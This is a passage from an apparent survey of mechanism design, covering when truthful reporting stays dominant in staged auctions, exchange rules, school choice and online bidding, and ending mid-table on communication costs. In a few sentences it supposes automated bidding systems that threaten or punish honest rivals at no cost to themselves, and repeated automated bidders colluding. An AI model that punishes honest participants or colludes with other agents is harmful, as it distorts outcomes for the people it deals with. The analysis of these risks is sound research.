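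They also prove that with any further disclosure in this auction, truthfulness would no longer be a dominant strategy. Suppose the price is 5, Ann values the item at 6 and decides before Bob, and all the other bidders leave. If Bob could tell whether Ann has stayed, he could plan to stay if she does and leave if she doesn't. Ann could then at best pay 6 for an item worth 6 to her if she stayed, so she would do better to leave and get a chance to buy it for 5. Any extra detail about the current price would let some bidder make a plan like Bob's.

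The danger comes from breaking ties by lottery. The auctioneer could instead ask bidders in turn and stop as soon as only one remains, which gives ties to whoever comes later in the order. Leaving would then always be final, and the auctioneer could announce every decision immediately. However, tied bidders would no longer have equal chances of winning.

### Auctions that refine bids step by step

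In a clock auction, bidders report only whether they will stay in. *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions* (Kress and Boutilier, 2004) examined whether an auctioneer could ask for more detail in each round. In its auctions, a bidder sends one of several messages per round, each making her bid more precise. The auctioneer can rank any two sequences of messages as higher or lower bids. Only a bidder with a strictly highest sequence can win, only the winner pays, and nobody has to accept a loss.

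Under these conditions, bidders can have dominant strategies only if waiting never makes the item cheaper. Suppose a bidder could win for 6 in round 3 or for 4 in round 5. She should wait if her rivals will let her win in round 5. But other rivals might behave identically up to round 3 and then match or beat every later bid she makes. She should win in round 3 against those rivals, so no single plan is best against both groups.

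Kress and Boutilier then add a rule that removes bidders as soon as someone outbids them. Under this rule, a bidder who might still win profitably in a later round must send the same message she would send if her value were higher, so the message conveys only that she is still interested. More detail can matter only in the last round in which she could win at a profit. They conclude, from proofs they only sketch, that two possible replies are enough in every round except perhaps the last, so such an auction has to look much like an ascending clock auction.

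In their simplest example, the auctioneer announces rising prices and asks each active bidder for a yes or a no. If only one bidder says yes, that bidder buys at the announced price. If everyone says no, the item stays unsold, which avoids the lottery but loses some sales. In a second version, the auctioneer holds back one randomly chosen bidder in each round. If all the others say no, the held-back bidder buys at the previous price. Otherwise, the auctioneer asks the held-back bidder too. In both versions, saying yes whenever one's value exceeds the price is a dominant strategy. In simulations, the second version, which always sells the item, came much closer to the best possible allocation.

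### Top trading cycles

Procedures without money can also disclose information safely. In *top trading cycles*, every participant starts with an object and points to the owner of the object she likes best, who may be herself. At least one cycle always forms. Everyone in a cycle takes the object she pointed to and leaves, and the rest point again. Liu and Zeng (2026), in *Equity in Obviously Strategy-Proof Exchange*, describe why economists have used it as a benchmark for decades. If participants can have any strict ranking of the objects, it is the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient and never gives anyone something worse than what she brought. (Efficient means that no other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.)

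Truthful pointing would no longer be a dominant strategy if people pointed in public. Suppose Ann owns a, Bob owns b and Cara owns c, and Ann ranks them b, c, a. Ann points first. Bob will keep b whatever happens. Cara plans to keep c if Ann points to Bob, and to point to Ann if Ann points to her. Ann ends up with a, her last choice, if she truthfully points to Bob, but gets c, her second choice, if she points to Cara.

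Chew and Wang devised a staged version that prevents this, and Wang and Zheng prove that truthful reporting is dominant in it. Each stage has up to three steps:

1. Renounce: the owners simultaneously either claim something they own or give up their claim to all of it.
2. Designate: if nobody has claimed anything, each owner privately names another owner as a trading partner.
3. Assert: owners who have claimed something of their own, or whose choices of partner form a cycle, pick the exact item they want and leave.

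The last step is there because one participant can own several items in the general version. An owner whose chosen partner is still in the market waits without answering again. Owners always know which people and items remain, but not whom others have named.

In the example, Bob claims b and leaves. Cara sees that he has gone but not that Ann wanted b. If Ann and Cara are both still there, Ann's favourite of what is left is now c. Cara may still refuse to trade, but she cannot make her refusal depend on whether Ann wanted b.

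In general, a participant can influence what others learn only by leaving, and once she leaves, she has her item. Wang and Zheng show that her choice of partner cannot set off a chain of reactions before she leaves. If two different choices would both keep her in the market, the others see exactly the same events after either one.

### Menu mechanisms

In serial dictatorship and top trading cycles, people choose from what they might receive. Mackenzie and Zhou (2022) study this format in general in *Menu mechanisms*. Whenever a participant acts, he picks from a menu of his possible assignments, and he is truthful if he picks his favourite. Their results assume that people care only about what they receive.

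Mackenzie and Zhou show that picking favourites is dominant if the underlying rule is strategy-proof and the procedure meets two further conditions. A participant must either never be able to repeat an earlier choice or never be able to pick something he has passed over. And whenever somebody can infer something about another participant's choices, that participant's assignment must already be settled. (The theorem also requires that a participant might have any strict ranking of his assignments, so it covers auctions only indirectly.)

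The guarantee is stronger than ordinary dominance. Under Mackenzie and Zhou's conditions, picking the favourite from each menu remains the best choice even after a participant has made a mistake, whatever the others have done so far. A menu always contains a favourite, whereas a form may offer no truthful category after a false answer.

School choice provides a practical example. In *student-proposing deferred acceptance*, each student applies to a school, and each school provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others. A rejected student then applies to another school. She learns from the rejection that other students wanted the same place. But if that is all she learns, her plan is a list of schools in the order she would apply to them, like the list she would submit in a sealed procedure. She has no way to punish or reward anyone for an application. This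 argument covers only the students, and the procedure is no longer strategy-proof if schools can also misstate their preferences.

Keeping choices private may not be enough to make truthful choice dominant. Mackenzie and Zhou construct a procedure with two people and three objects in which neither person can observe the other's choices, but one can infer what the other picked first. He can then react as if he had seen it, so truthful choice is not dominant. A designer therefore has to consider what people can infer from the questions they receive, as well as what the organiser announces.

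*Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) examines a narrower format in which each participant receives the last object they picked. This requirement limits which rules the format can implement. Menu mechanisms don't have this limit, because a participant may receive something they never picked. Both formats can be slow, since one person's menu often depends on another's choice.

### Procedures that can be completely public

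If Mackenzie and Zhou's theorem applies to a procedure, it still applies when the organiser conceals more. But secrecy never helps to achieve obvious dominance. Li's test for obvious dominance compares worst and best possible outcomes, and what the others know doesn't change which outcomes are possible after each action. Giving a participant more information leaves her fewer possibilities to compare, which can only make the test easier to pass.

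Bade and Gonczarowski prove a *gradual revelation principle* for this standard. If a rule can be carried out in obviously dominant strategies, it can be carried out that way by a procedure in which participants act one at a time and each choice narrows down what that participant's preferences could be. As soon as a participant can reveal everything without losing obvious dominance, she does so. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* (Mackenzie, 2020) gives a version that also covers rules with random outcomes. It converts any obviously strategy-proof procedure into a "round table", where participants take turns making public announcements about their private information.

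In a completely public procedure, a strategy is dominant if and only if it is obviously dominant. Nagel and Saitto credit this result to Mackenzie. The earlier argument about a report revealed to everyone applies to every report in such a procedure, because all the other participants can react to each one together.

*Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2024) defines standards between ordinary and obvious strategy-proofness by dividing the participants into groups. Each participant treats the strategies of her own group as fixed, perhaps because the members have talked beforehand. For participants outside her group, she assumes the worst if she tells the truth and the best if she lies. Putting everyone in one group gives ordinary strategy-proofness, and putting each participant in a separate group gives obvious strategy-proofness.

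### Rules that need some secrecy

Few familiar rules have a procedure that stays truthful under full disclosure.

| Rule | Can truth stay dominant when everything is public? |
|---|---|
| Second-price sale of one item | Yes, with a clock that makes leaving final |
| Serial dictatorship | Yes, if people choose in order of priority |
| Lowest of the voters' ideal points on a line | Yes |
| Median of the voters' ideal points | No |
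| Efficient sale of several goods in which losers pay nothing | No |
| Top trading cycles with unrestricted rankings | No |
| Stable matching | Not in general |

Suppose voters are choosing a tax rate, and each likes a rate less the further it is above or below her ideal. To find the lowest ideal rate, the organiser can start with the lowest possible rate and raise it until somebody says stop. A voter who says stop before her ideal gets a rate that is too low for her. If she waits, the rate gets closer to her ideal, even if somebody else says stop before it reaches it.

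The median rule has no such procedure. The first speaker might truthfully name her ideal rate and then see everyone else name the rate she likes least. If she had lied, everyone else might have named her ideal. Bade and Gonczarowski use this comparison to show that median voting is not obviously strategy-proof, although it is strategy-proof when votes are sealed.

They find the same problem when an auctioneer sells more than one good. For example, an ascending auction for a bottle of wine is followed by another for a violin. A bidder values the wine at 4 and the violin at 10, and the price of the wine stands at 3. If she stays, she might lose both auctions, whereas if she leaves, she might get the violin for nothing. Staying is therefore not obviously dominant, even though she values the goods independently. Staying does no harm as long as the violin bidders know nothing about the wine auction.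 If they know about it, they can plan to outbid her if she stayed and let her win if she left.

The options are similarly limited when people exchange objects without money. Li showed that top trading cycles is not obviously strategy-proof. If people may rank the objects in any way, it is also the only strategy-proof rule that is efficient and leaves no one worse off than they started. Liu and Zeng therefore conclude that no rule with those two properties can be obviously strategy-proof in that setting.

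An exception arises when everyone agrees on how the houses are ordered, for example by size, and each person likes a house less the further it is from her ideal. The *Crawler* rule, which Sophie Bade proposed in 2019, goes through the houses from smallest to largest and finds the first owner whose favourite is her own house or a smaller one. She takes her favourite and leaves. Everyone who holds that house, or one between it and her old house, moves up to the next larger house, and the search begins again. This rule is efficient, leaves nobody worse off and is obviously strategy-proof.

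Liu and Zeng argue that obviously strategy-proof exchange rules give up some fairness. When everyone's favourite belongs to one of two participants, top trading cycles lets those two swap, so both get their favourites. With at least four participants, no efficient and obviously strategy-proof exchange rule that leaves nobody worse off can guarantee that both do. Liu and Zeng's own rule, Designator, guarantees that at least one of them does.

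A matching of students to schools is *stable* if no student and school would both prefer each other to their current matches. Nagel and Saitto note that obviously strategy-proof procedures for stable matching exist only under strong restrictions on preferences. Truthful reporting can therefore remain a dominant strategy for students in staged deferred acceptance when applications are private, but in general not when they are public.

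### Clock auctions for several identical items

Even a clock auction can fail to keep bidders truthful if its underlying rule isn't strategy-proof. *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) models the 2020 sale of 5G frequencies in France. In each round, every bidder says how many identical items she wants at the current price, and she can never ask for more than before. The auctioneer reveals the total demand. The price rises until demand no longer exceeds supply, and then everyone pays the same price per item.

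*Straightforward bidding* means asking for the number of items that would be most profitable if the auction ended immediately. It is a dominant strategy when only one item is for sale. With several, a bidder may do better by asking for less, because this can end the auction sooner and lower the price of everything she buys.

Suppose there are two items and the price starts at 1. Ann values a first item at 10 and a second at 7. Bob wants only one, which he values at 6. If Ann bids straightforwardly, she asks for two until Bob leaves at 6. She pays 12 for items worth 17 to her and earns 5. If she asks for only one from the start, the auction ends at once, and she pays 1 for an item worth 10 and earns 9. Bob bids the same way in both cases, so Ann's gain from understating her demand doesn't depend on how he reacts, and hiding her bids would not remove it.

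Zeroual and colleagues compute the best strategy for a bidder whose rivals all bid straightforwardly. She knows how likely different values are for her rivals, but not their actual values. After each round, she uses the total demand to estimate how demand will fall as the price rises. She then weighs the benefit of ending the auction early against the value of the items she would give up. Under this strategy, she never asks for more items than she would if she bid straightforwardly.

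The computed strategy was tested in simulated auctions with 11 items, a starting price of 70 and increments of 3, all taken from the French sale. The benchmark was a bidder who knew her rivals' values exactly. With values drawn from a uniform distribution, straightforward bidding earned about 88% of the benchmark profit and the computed strategy earned 94% to 95%. The advantage is modest, but it shows that truthful demand is not the best response even to truthful rivals.

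If high demand tends to persist, the bidder's expected profit from the computed strategy does not fall when her rivals ask for less than they would under straightforward bidding, including when they all use the same strategy. In a real sale, however, she would have to estimate the distribution of her rivals' values, which telecoms companies keep secret.

A different pricing rule can make truthful bidding dominant again. In Lawrence Ausubel's 2004 auction, prices also rise in rounds, but a winner may pay a different price for each item, depending on when rivals' demand fell far enough to secure it for her. This removes the incentive to ask for fewer items than she wants, provided each extra item is worth no more to her than the one before. But Nagel and Saitto point out that truthful bidding is no longer dominant if bidders can see when their rivals drop out.

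## What remains when dominance is lost

When bidders in Ausubel's auction can see their rivals drop out, truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy but is still an ex-post equilibrium. *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings* (Schummer and Velez, 2019) shows that much the same holds whenever participants report their types one after another under a strategy-proof rule.

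Such an equilibrium doesn't depend on how likely the different types are, but Nagel and Saitto point out that rational participants will reach it only if they hold the right beliefs about one another's strategies. Anyone who is indifferent between several actions must also choose the one the others expect, a requirement that fails in ordinary auctions.

### Costless punishment

One can fairly object that no sensible participant would carry out the plans that defeat dominance in the misordered dictatorship, where Ann sometimes has to give up the item she likes better. The same objection fails for the serial second-price auction.

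Schummer and Velez consider a last bidder who bids truthfully unless someone has already bid more than the item is worth to him, in which case he bids zero. Suppose Ann values the item at 3 and bids first, Bob values it at 8 and follows this plan, and the highest bid allowed is 10. If Ann bids 3, Bob wins and she gets nothing. If she bids 10, Bob bids zero and she gets the item for free. The item then goes to the bidder who values it less and the seller earns nothing, although neither bidder has made a mistake. Once Ann has bid 10, Bob could win only by paying 10 for something worth 8 to him, and every losing bid leaves him equally well off.

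Schummer and Velez trace the problem to the second-price rule being *bossy*, meaning that a participant can change its report in a way that affects another's welfare but not its own. Bob's losing bid sets the price Ann pays. He can reward her by bidding zero or punish her by bidding just below her bid, and neither changes his own payoff.

Threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. A bidding program with fixed replies can make a credible threat because it will follow its instructions even at a loss. Under a bossy rule, however, the threat is credible without that commitment. Training may not remove the threat, because if a system's reward depends only on its own profit, every losing bid earns the same reward and the truthful one isn't favoured.

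Participants may also tell lies that do them no harm, even when they have no wish to influence others. Velez and Brown (2026), in *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium*, study sealed procedures in which participants make mistakes but choose better-paying reports more often. In one of their examples, bids can be 1, 2 or 3, and Ann values the item at 3 and Bob at 2. Both know this. Ann bids 3, and Bob loses whether he bids 1 or 2, so he chooses each half the time. The price is then 1 half the time, although it would always be 2 if he were truthful. Velez and Brown prove that the kind of behaviour they study can settle into this pattern.

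Uncertainty can discourage such lies. Suppose Bob thought that Ann might bid only 1. If she did, a bid of 1 would tie with hers and give him an even chance of gaining 1, whereas a bid of 2 would gain him 1 for sure. Velez and Brown show that the sealed second-price auction works as intended if bidders consider every combination of the others' values possible. If their beliefs can rule out some combinations, a sealed procedure is safe under all shared beliefs only if its rule is both strategy-proof and not bossy.

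Reporting in rounds removes this protection. Once Bob hears a bid of 3, he knows he can't win at a profit, whatever he believed before the auction.

### Rules under which no reaction is free

Under a *non-bossy* rule, a false report that doesn't change the participant's own welfare doesn't change anyone else's either. Top trading cycles, the median voting rule and the uniform rule for rationing a good (described below) are all non-bossy.

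With two participants, non-bossiness is enough to protect truthfulness from self-interested reactions. Suppose Ann reports first and Bob second. Since the rule is strategy-proof, the truth is one of Bob's best replies to whatever Ann has reported. Any other best reply gives him the same welfare as the truth, so by non-bossiness it gives Ann the same welfare too. She can therefore treat Bob as if he will be truthful, and then her best choice is the truth.

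The argument still works with more participants if everyone knows everyone else's type. Schummer and Velez show that if all of them respond optimally at every point, each ends up as well off as if everyone had told the truth, even though some may lie.

Reporting in rounds can remove bad outcomes that a sealed procedure allows. Velez and Brown describe two homeowners who would each like to swap houses. In a sealed procedure, if each expects the other to ask to keep their current house, neither gains by asking to swap, so they may not swap. If they report in turn and the first asks to swap, the second can see this and gets the better house by agreeing, so the first has good reason to ask.

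Punishment is still possible under non-bossy rules. A program could refuse every swap that follows an honest request, but its owner would then miss out on the better house. So the objection that hostile reactions are irrational is partly justified under these rules, provided that participants know what they would lose by reacting this way.

### A false inference in a rationing problem

Participants may be wrong about that loss. Schummer and Velez construct an example in which a participant has a strict incentive to lie, even though the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy and everyone responds optimally given their beliefs.

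Ann, Bob, Cara and Dan have to divide 4 units of a good. Each has an ideal amount, called a peak, and loses 1 for every unit above or below it. The *uniform rule* divides the good according to the peaks they report:

- If they ask for more than 4 units in total, everyone gets the same share, except that anyone who asked for less than this share gets only what they asked for.
- If they ask for less than 4 units in total, everyone again gets the same share, except that anyone who asked for more than this share gets what they asked for.

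They report publicly, in alphabetical order. Everybody knows that the six combinations of peaks in the table are equally likely and that Bob's peak is 1 or 2 in each row.

| Ann's peak | Bob's peak | Cara's peak | Dan's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the true peaks are 3, 1, 0 and 0. They add up to 4, so if everyone is truthful, everyone gets exactly what they want. But in the equilibrium that Schummer and Velez describe, Ann reports 2.5 whenever her peak is 3, because Bob would react to a report of 3 by reporting 2, whatever his own peak. Everyone else tells the truth.

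| Reports by Ann, Bob, Cara and Dan | Ann gets | Bob gets | Cara gets | Dan gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, 0 (all truthful) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5, 1, 0, 0 (Ann understates) | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3, 2, 0, 0 (Ann is truthful and Bob reacts) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ann ends up half a unit short of her peak if she understates it and a whole unit short if she reports it truthfully. If Bob's peak is 2, she gets 2 units either way. She doesn't know his peak when she reports, so understating is strictly better for her.

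Bob's reaction rests on a false inference. Nobody reports 3 in this equilibrium, so when Ann does, Bob has to guess which peak would lead her to do so. He concludes that her peak is 2, which would mean that Cara and Dan also want 2 units each. Demand would then be so high that everyone who asked for at least 1 unit would get exactly 1, so Bob thinks he can report 2 without making himself or anyone else worse off. But Cara and Dan want nothing, so Ann's honest report would harm both her and Bob, who would get 2 units when he wanted only 1.

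This guess has some basis. If Ann's peak were 2, she would get 1 unit from any report of 1 or more, so she would lose nothing by reporting 3. If her peak were 3, she could lose half a unit by reporting it.

Schummer and Velez use *sequential equilibrium*, which requires each participant to respond optimally at every point. It also requires participants' beliefs after an unexpected report to match what they would infer if everyone occasionally made mistakes, in the limit as those mistakes become vanishingly rare. Bob's belief meets this requirement if Ann reports 3 by mistake far more often when her peak is 2 than when it is 2.5 or 3. The equilibrium also passes stricter tests based on whether an unexpected report could have been a deliberate signal.

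### Anonymous reports in random order

In that example, knowing Ann's peak helps participants predict Cara's and Dan's. Schummer and Velez's next example has no such connection between peaks, but participants hear reports without learning who made them.

There are now 8 units to divide. Ann, Bob and Cara each usually have a peak of 2.5, but occasionally 2.9 or 3. Dan's peak is usually 0, but occasionally 2 or 3. The organiser asks them in random order and announces each report without saying who made it. In the equilibrium that Schummer and Velez construct, nobody who goes first reports 3, even if their peak is 3.

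Suppose Ann goes first and her peak is 3. If she reports it, Bob and Cara conclude that the report came from Dan. They then expect everyone who has yet to report to want at least 2.5 units, in which case they would get 2 units each even if they exaggerated. So they report 3, unless Dan reports 0 before they do, in which case they go back to reporting truthfully.

| When Dan reports, after Ann has reported 3 | What the others report, in order | Ann gets |
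|---|---|---|
| Immediately after Ann | 0, 2.5, 2.5 | 3 |
| Between Bob and Cara | 3, 0, 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Last | 3, 3, 0 | about 2.67 |

These cases are equally likely, so Ann would get about 2.81 units on average. By reporting 2.9, she almost always gets 2.9, which is closer to her peak.

The set-up resembles one in which an organiser publishes running totals of the preferences submitted so far. Schummer and Velez mention that parents in Wake County, North Carolina, can see aggregate information about earlier school applications. Some Estonian municipalities list individual families' kindergarten preferences on a public website.

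### The beliefs that rule such lies out

Schummer and Velez identify a condition on beliefs, called *Cartesian support*, under which these failures cannot occur. It requires that participants' types can be mixed freely. If one participant's type in any possible combination is replaced with her type from another possible combination, the result must also be possible. The 4-unit example violates this condition because Ann can have a peak of 3 and Cara can have a peak of 2, but never together.

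Suppose the order of reporting is fixed, the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, and beliefs have Cartesian support. Then every sequential equilibrium leaves all participants as well off as truthful reporting would, and telling the truth is a best response for each of them. With Cartesian support, whatever Bob concluded about Ann, he could not rule out that Cara and Dan wanted nothing. Exaggerating might then leave him with too much, so it would no longer seem harmless.

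When reporting is random and anonymous, every participant must also have the same set of possible types, and every combination of those types must be possible. The rule must be weakly anonymous, meaning that a participant's welfare doesn't change if the others swap reports among themselves. Under these conditions, Bob may still be wrong about who has reported, but he cannot conclude that no one left to report has a low peak.

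The condition depends only on which combinations of types are possible. Types may be strongly correlated as long as no combination has probability zero, and Schummer and Velez note that almost all beliefs in a finite model satisfy the condition. It fails when one participant is certain that two others are siblings with identical preferences, or rivals with opposite ones. Copies of one AI system acting for the same client could be a similar case. When the condition fails, there is no general limit on the loss, because scaling up everyone's payoffs scales up the loss too.

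Even when the condition holds, the theorem supports truthful reporting only if the other participants respond optimally. It does not apply if one of them is a program that punishes honesty even when doing so lowers its own payoff. It also does not cover the second-price auction, which is "bossy", meaning that a losing bidder can change what the winner pays without changing its own outcome.

### As-if dominant strategies

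When reports arrive in stages, some bossy rules can still meet a weaker standard, Nagel and Saitto's as-if dominance. This standard assumes a participant who overlooks that others might react.

They call behaviour *coarse* if it ignores whatever the participant has learned about others beyond what it needs to know in order to act. A strategy is *coarsely optimal* if it does at least as well as any alternative against every coarse behaviour of the others, whatever the participant's type. A procedure is *as-if dominant* if it meets two conditions:

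1. Every participant has at least one coarsely optimal strategy.
2. Whenever all participants use coarsely optimal strategies, the result is an ex-post equilibrium, whichever of these strategies they choose.

Under the first condition, the procedure looks dominant to someone who ignores how others will react. Under the second, if a participant is indifferent between several coarsely optimal strategies, their choice among them must not give anyone else a reason to change strategy.

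Every procedure with dominant strategies is as-if dominant, but some as-if dominant procedures have no dominant strategies. One is an open-outcry auction, in which bidders shout out offers in rounds. Each new offer must exceed the bidder's own last one, and the auction ends when nobody makes a new offer. If the others' offers don't depend on hers, a bidder can do no better than to make the smallest offer that could put her in the lead, as long as it is below her value. This strategy isn't dominant, because the others' offers may depend on hers. Suppose Ann values the item at 10, and Bob plans to give up if she jumps straight to 5 but to keep raising the price to 10 if she goes up in small steps. She then earns 5 if she jumps and nothing if she goes up in small steps.

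The *ultimatum game* fails the test. One player proposes how to split a dollar, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A proposer who thinks the reply can't depend on the offer should demand the whole dollar. But the responder gets nothing from that offer whether she accepts or rejects it, so accepting only positive offers is also coarsely optimal for her. If she does that, the proposer gets nothing, and he would have done better to offer her a cent. As in the second-price auction, the problem arises because a player can react this way without losing anything.

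Nagel and Saitto also prove that coarse behavior by the others could have produced anything a participant sees during a procedure. Someone who overlooks the others' reactions will therefore see nothing in a single run that contradicts their view of the others. In the open-outcry auction, for example, Ann sees Bob go on bidding after her small steps, but not what he would have done after a jump.

### Why eBay hides the highest bid

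Bidders in online auctions live in different time zones and want to bid when it suits them, so it's impractical to run a clock auction, where they would all have to watch a rising price. eBay instead runs a second-price auction in which bidders can submit a maximum bid at any time before the deadline and raise it later. During the auction, they can see the losing bids but not the highest one.

In Nagel and Saitto's model of such auctions, truthful bidding stays a dominant strategy only if bidders learn nothing before they bid except the reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. As-if dominance allows the platform to reveal much more. It holds exactly when nobody can learn whether a rival has bid at least a given amount until the final price is certain to reach that amount.

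Suppose Carl values a camera at 90 and bids 90, and another bidder has bid 40. Dora, who values the camera at 60, then visits the site. If she can't see Carl's bid, she has a reason to bid 60, because as far as she knows she might win. Carl then wins at a price of 60 and makes a profit of 30.

If Dora could see Carl's bid, she would know she couldn't win at a profit, so bidding 60 and staying out would be equally good for her. She could plan to bid 60 against a bid of 90 and to stay out against a bid of 100. Carl would then do better to bid 100, because he would win, pay 40 and make a profit of 50.

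Revealing the losing bid of 40 gives no such opening. Everybody already knows that the camera will sell for at least 40. A visitor who values it at 30 could affect the outcome only by bidding more than 40, and she might then win and pay more than it is worth to her.

Nagel and Saitto prove that a platform cannot disclose more than eBay's auction format does without losing as-if dominance. In this format, bidders can see the reserve price, who has bid, when they bid and how much the losers offered. The car auction site Copart, the art platform Auctionet and the US government's surplus auctions also use it.

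Hiding the highest bid also discourages sellers from bidding on their own goods to push up the price. If the seller could see Carl's bid of 90, he could bid 89 under a false name at little risk. If he can't see it, he may outbid his only buyer. Nagel and Saitto show that such bids don't raise the seller's expected revenue if he has set the best reserve price and bidders' values are independent draws from a distribution that meets a standard regularity condition. The result holds for an equilibrium in which each bidder visits once, bids truthfully and leaves. If a bidder learned more than the format reveals in that equilibrium, false bids could be profitable.

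### Other procedures and learned reporters

Ausubel's auction with visible drop-outs is also as-if dominant, and so are staged versions of top trading cycles and deferred acceptance. In Nagel and Saitto's version of deferred acceptance, students see their provisional place after every round, so they learn when a school rejected them and can make their next application depend on the timing. Applying truthfully is then an ex-post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

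In these three procedures, truthful reporting is also the only strategy that survives repeated elimination of inferior strategies, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Each step compares only the strategies left by the previous one. A participant therefore doesn't have to assume that the others are truthful, only that they avoid inferior strategies and expect one another to do the same. The conclusion still holds if some participants ignore how others react, because truthful reporting is the only strategy that looks dominant to them.

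The case for as-if dominance depends partly on the limits of human reasoning. Nagel and Saitto describe people who find it hard to work out how others might react, and who ignore those reactions to save effort.

Whether Nagel and Saitto's model fits a learned reporter depends largely on the opponents the reporter faced in training. It does not have to imagine how others will react if it has met their reactions there. A bidding system that has played thousands of auctions against rivals who give up after a jump will have earned more by jumping, and training will reinforce the habit. A system trained only against rivals with fixed bids will have seen no reactions, and may well behave like the participant in the model.

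Under as-if dominance, even a system that anticipates reactions gains nothing by departing from its coarsely optimal strategy if all the others use theirs. This may not hold if the others have learned to punish or reward it. Nagel and Saitto recommend their standard for participants who meet only occasionally, because sophisticated participants who meet repeatedly may use the extra information to collude. Automated bidders often meet repeatedly, for instance in advertising auctions.

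### Picking objects one at a time

Another way to weaken dominance is to keep each decision simple and rely on the others to be truthful from then on. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* studies a format in which everyone receives the last object they picked. A participant keeps her choice unless the organiser later offers her a smaller menu without it.

The organiser therefore can't always ask for everything the rule depends on. Suppose there are four objects. Ann gets her favourite, and Bob gets whichever he prefers of the two that Ann likes least. The rule is strategy-proof because Ann always gets her favourite and Bob can't influence which two objects he chooses between. But the organiser can't tell from Ann's first pick which two she likes least. To find out, the organiser would have to offer her another menu, and she would then lose the favourite the rule assigns her.

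A rule avoids this deadlock if it satisfies *monotonic discoverability*. Suppose everyone holds a provisional object, and the organiser knows only how each participant ranks that object and the ones they like better. Under such a rule, this information is enough to establish either that everyone will get the object they hold or that at least one particular participant will not. In the second case, the organiser can take that participant's object away and offer them a new menu.

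Deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and the Boston mechanism all have this property. The Boston mechanism is a school choice rule that is not strategy-proof, so a rule can be easy to carry out in this format and still reward lying.

*Pick-an-object Mechanisms* proves a theorem about rules that never give anyone an object they like less than getting nothing. Such a rule can be carried out by picking objects in a *perfect ex-post equilibrium* if and only if it is strategy-proof and monotonically discoverable. In this kind of equilibrium, picking one's favourite, which is the truthful choice, is best at every point, whatever the others' preferences and whatever anyone has picked so far, provided that the others pick their favourites from then on. In an ordinary ex-post equilibrium, the truthful choice may no longer be best after somebody has made a mistake.

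For deferred acceptance, picking favourites is the only perfect ex-post equilibrium if each menu contains exactly the objects that the participant could still receive. If a rule meets the stricter conditions of being non-bossy and having some procedure that makes truthfulness obviously dominant, the organiser can use a pick-an-object procedure in which picking favourites is a dominant strategy.

### Gradual disclosure with a balanced budget

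Some groups have to give up dominance even when everyone reports at once. Suppose neighbours are deciding whether to build a shared path and want their payments to cover its cost exactly. If no outsider can make up a shortfall or take away a surplus, they generally cannot do this and also keep truthful reporting a dominant strategy.

Celik (2013), in *Sense and Suspense*, asks whether participants in such settings can still reveal their types gradually. The model assumes that types are independent, that everyone agrees on how likely each type is, and that higher types value some outcomes consistently more or less than lower types do. The standard is again sequential equilibrium. Truthfulness must be the best choice on average, given each participant's current beliefs about the others, but it may be a poor choice against particular types.

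In a sealed procedure that meets this standard, reporting the truth may be best only because participants are uncertain about one another. Celik illustrates this problem using an auction in which two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bidder who reports the higher value wins and pays half that amount. If neither bidder knows more than this about the other, reporting the truth is best on average.

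Now each bidder first announces "high" or "low", saying "high" with probability equal to their value for the item. Suppose Ann values the item at 0.6. If Bob says "high", she expects his value to be higher than she did before, and her best report is 0.8 if the payment rule stays the same. If he says "low", her best report is below 0.6.

Celik corrects this by adding payments between the bidders. The extra payment depends on what Ann and Bob announced before their final reports.

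| Announcements | Extra amount that Ann pays Bob |
|---|---|
| Both "high" | (a³ − b³)/6 |
| Both "low" | (b³ − a³)/6 |
| Ann "high", Bob "low" | 1/12 − (a³ + b³)/6 |
| Ann "low", Bob "high" | (a³ + b³)/6 − 1/12 |

A negative amount means Bob pays Ann. If Bob has said "high", a higher report costs Ann more, which exactly offsets her temptation to exaggerate. If he has said "low", a higher report costs her less, which offsets the temptation to understate. For example, if both say "high" and then report 0.8 and 0.6, Ann pays the seller 0.4 and Bob about 0.05. The seller receives the same amount as without the announcements, because the extra money only moves between the bidders.

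Before she knows Bob's announcement, Ann expects these extra payments to cancel out whether she says "high" or "low". She is therefore willing to choose between the two with the intended probabilities. Celik generalises this construction to any schedule of gradual disclosure, provided the decision rule is *ex-post monotone*. In an auction, a rule is ex-post monotone if raising a bidder's value never lowers her chance of winning, whatever the others' values.

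This guarantee depends much more on beliefs than ex-post equilibrium does. If Ann thinks high values are more common than the designer assumed, the payments no longer cancel out for her, and she may prefer to lie. Her inferences would also be wrong if a program announced "high" more or less often than the equilibrium requires.

Rules that are not ex-post monotone may still allow some gradual disclosure, but the order matters. Celik considers two bidders whose values are low, middle or high. A middle-value bidder wins half the time against a low-value rival, and a high-value bidder wins only against a middle-value rival. Otherwise nobody gets the item. If a high-value bidder learned that her rival's value was low, she would want to claim a middle value. She must therefore reveal whether her value is middle or high before she learns her rival's. A low-value bidder can wait to reveal hers, and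 may imitate a middle-value or high-value bidder until then.

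## The cost in messages of keeping truthfulness dominant

A designer who cannot find a safe staged procedure can always fall back on sealed full reports, but these may be too long to send. With m different items, a bidder may have to value 2^m bundles. Software can send much longer reports than a person, but 100 items make about 10^30 bundles, more than any computer could list.

### Three costs for one rule

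Rubinstein and colleagues measure how much communication a rule requires by counting the bits participants must send in the worst case under the best available procedure. That number depends on what the procedure has to achieve.

| Cost | What the procedure must do |
|---|---|
| Without incentives | Reach the rule's outcome when everyone follows instructions |
| Ex-post | Also set payments that make truthful reporting an ex-post equilibrium |
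| Dominant | Also set payments that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy |

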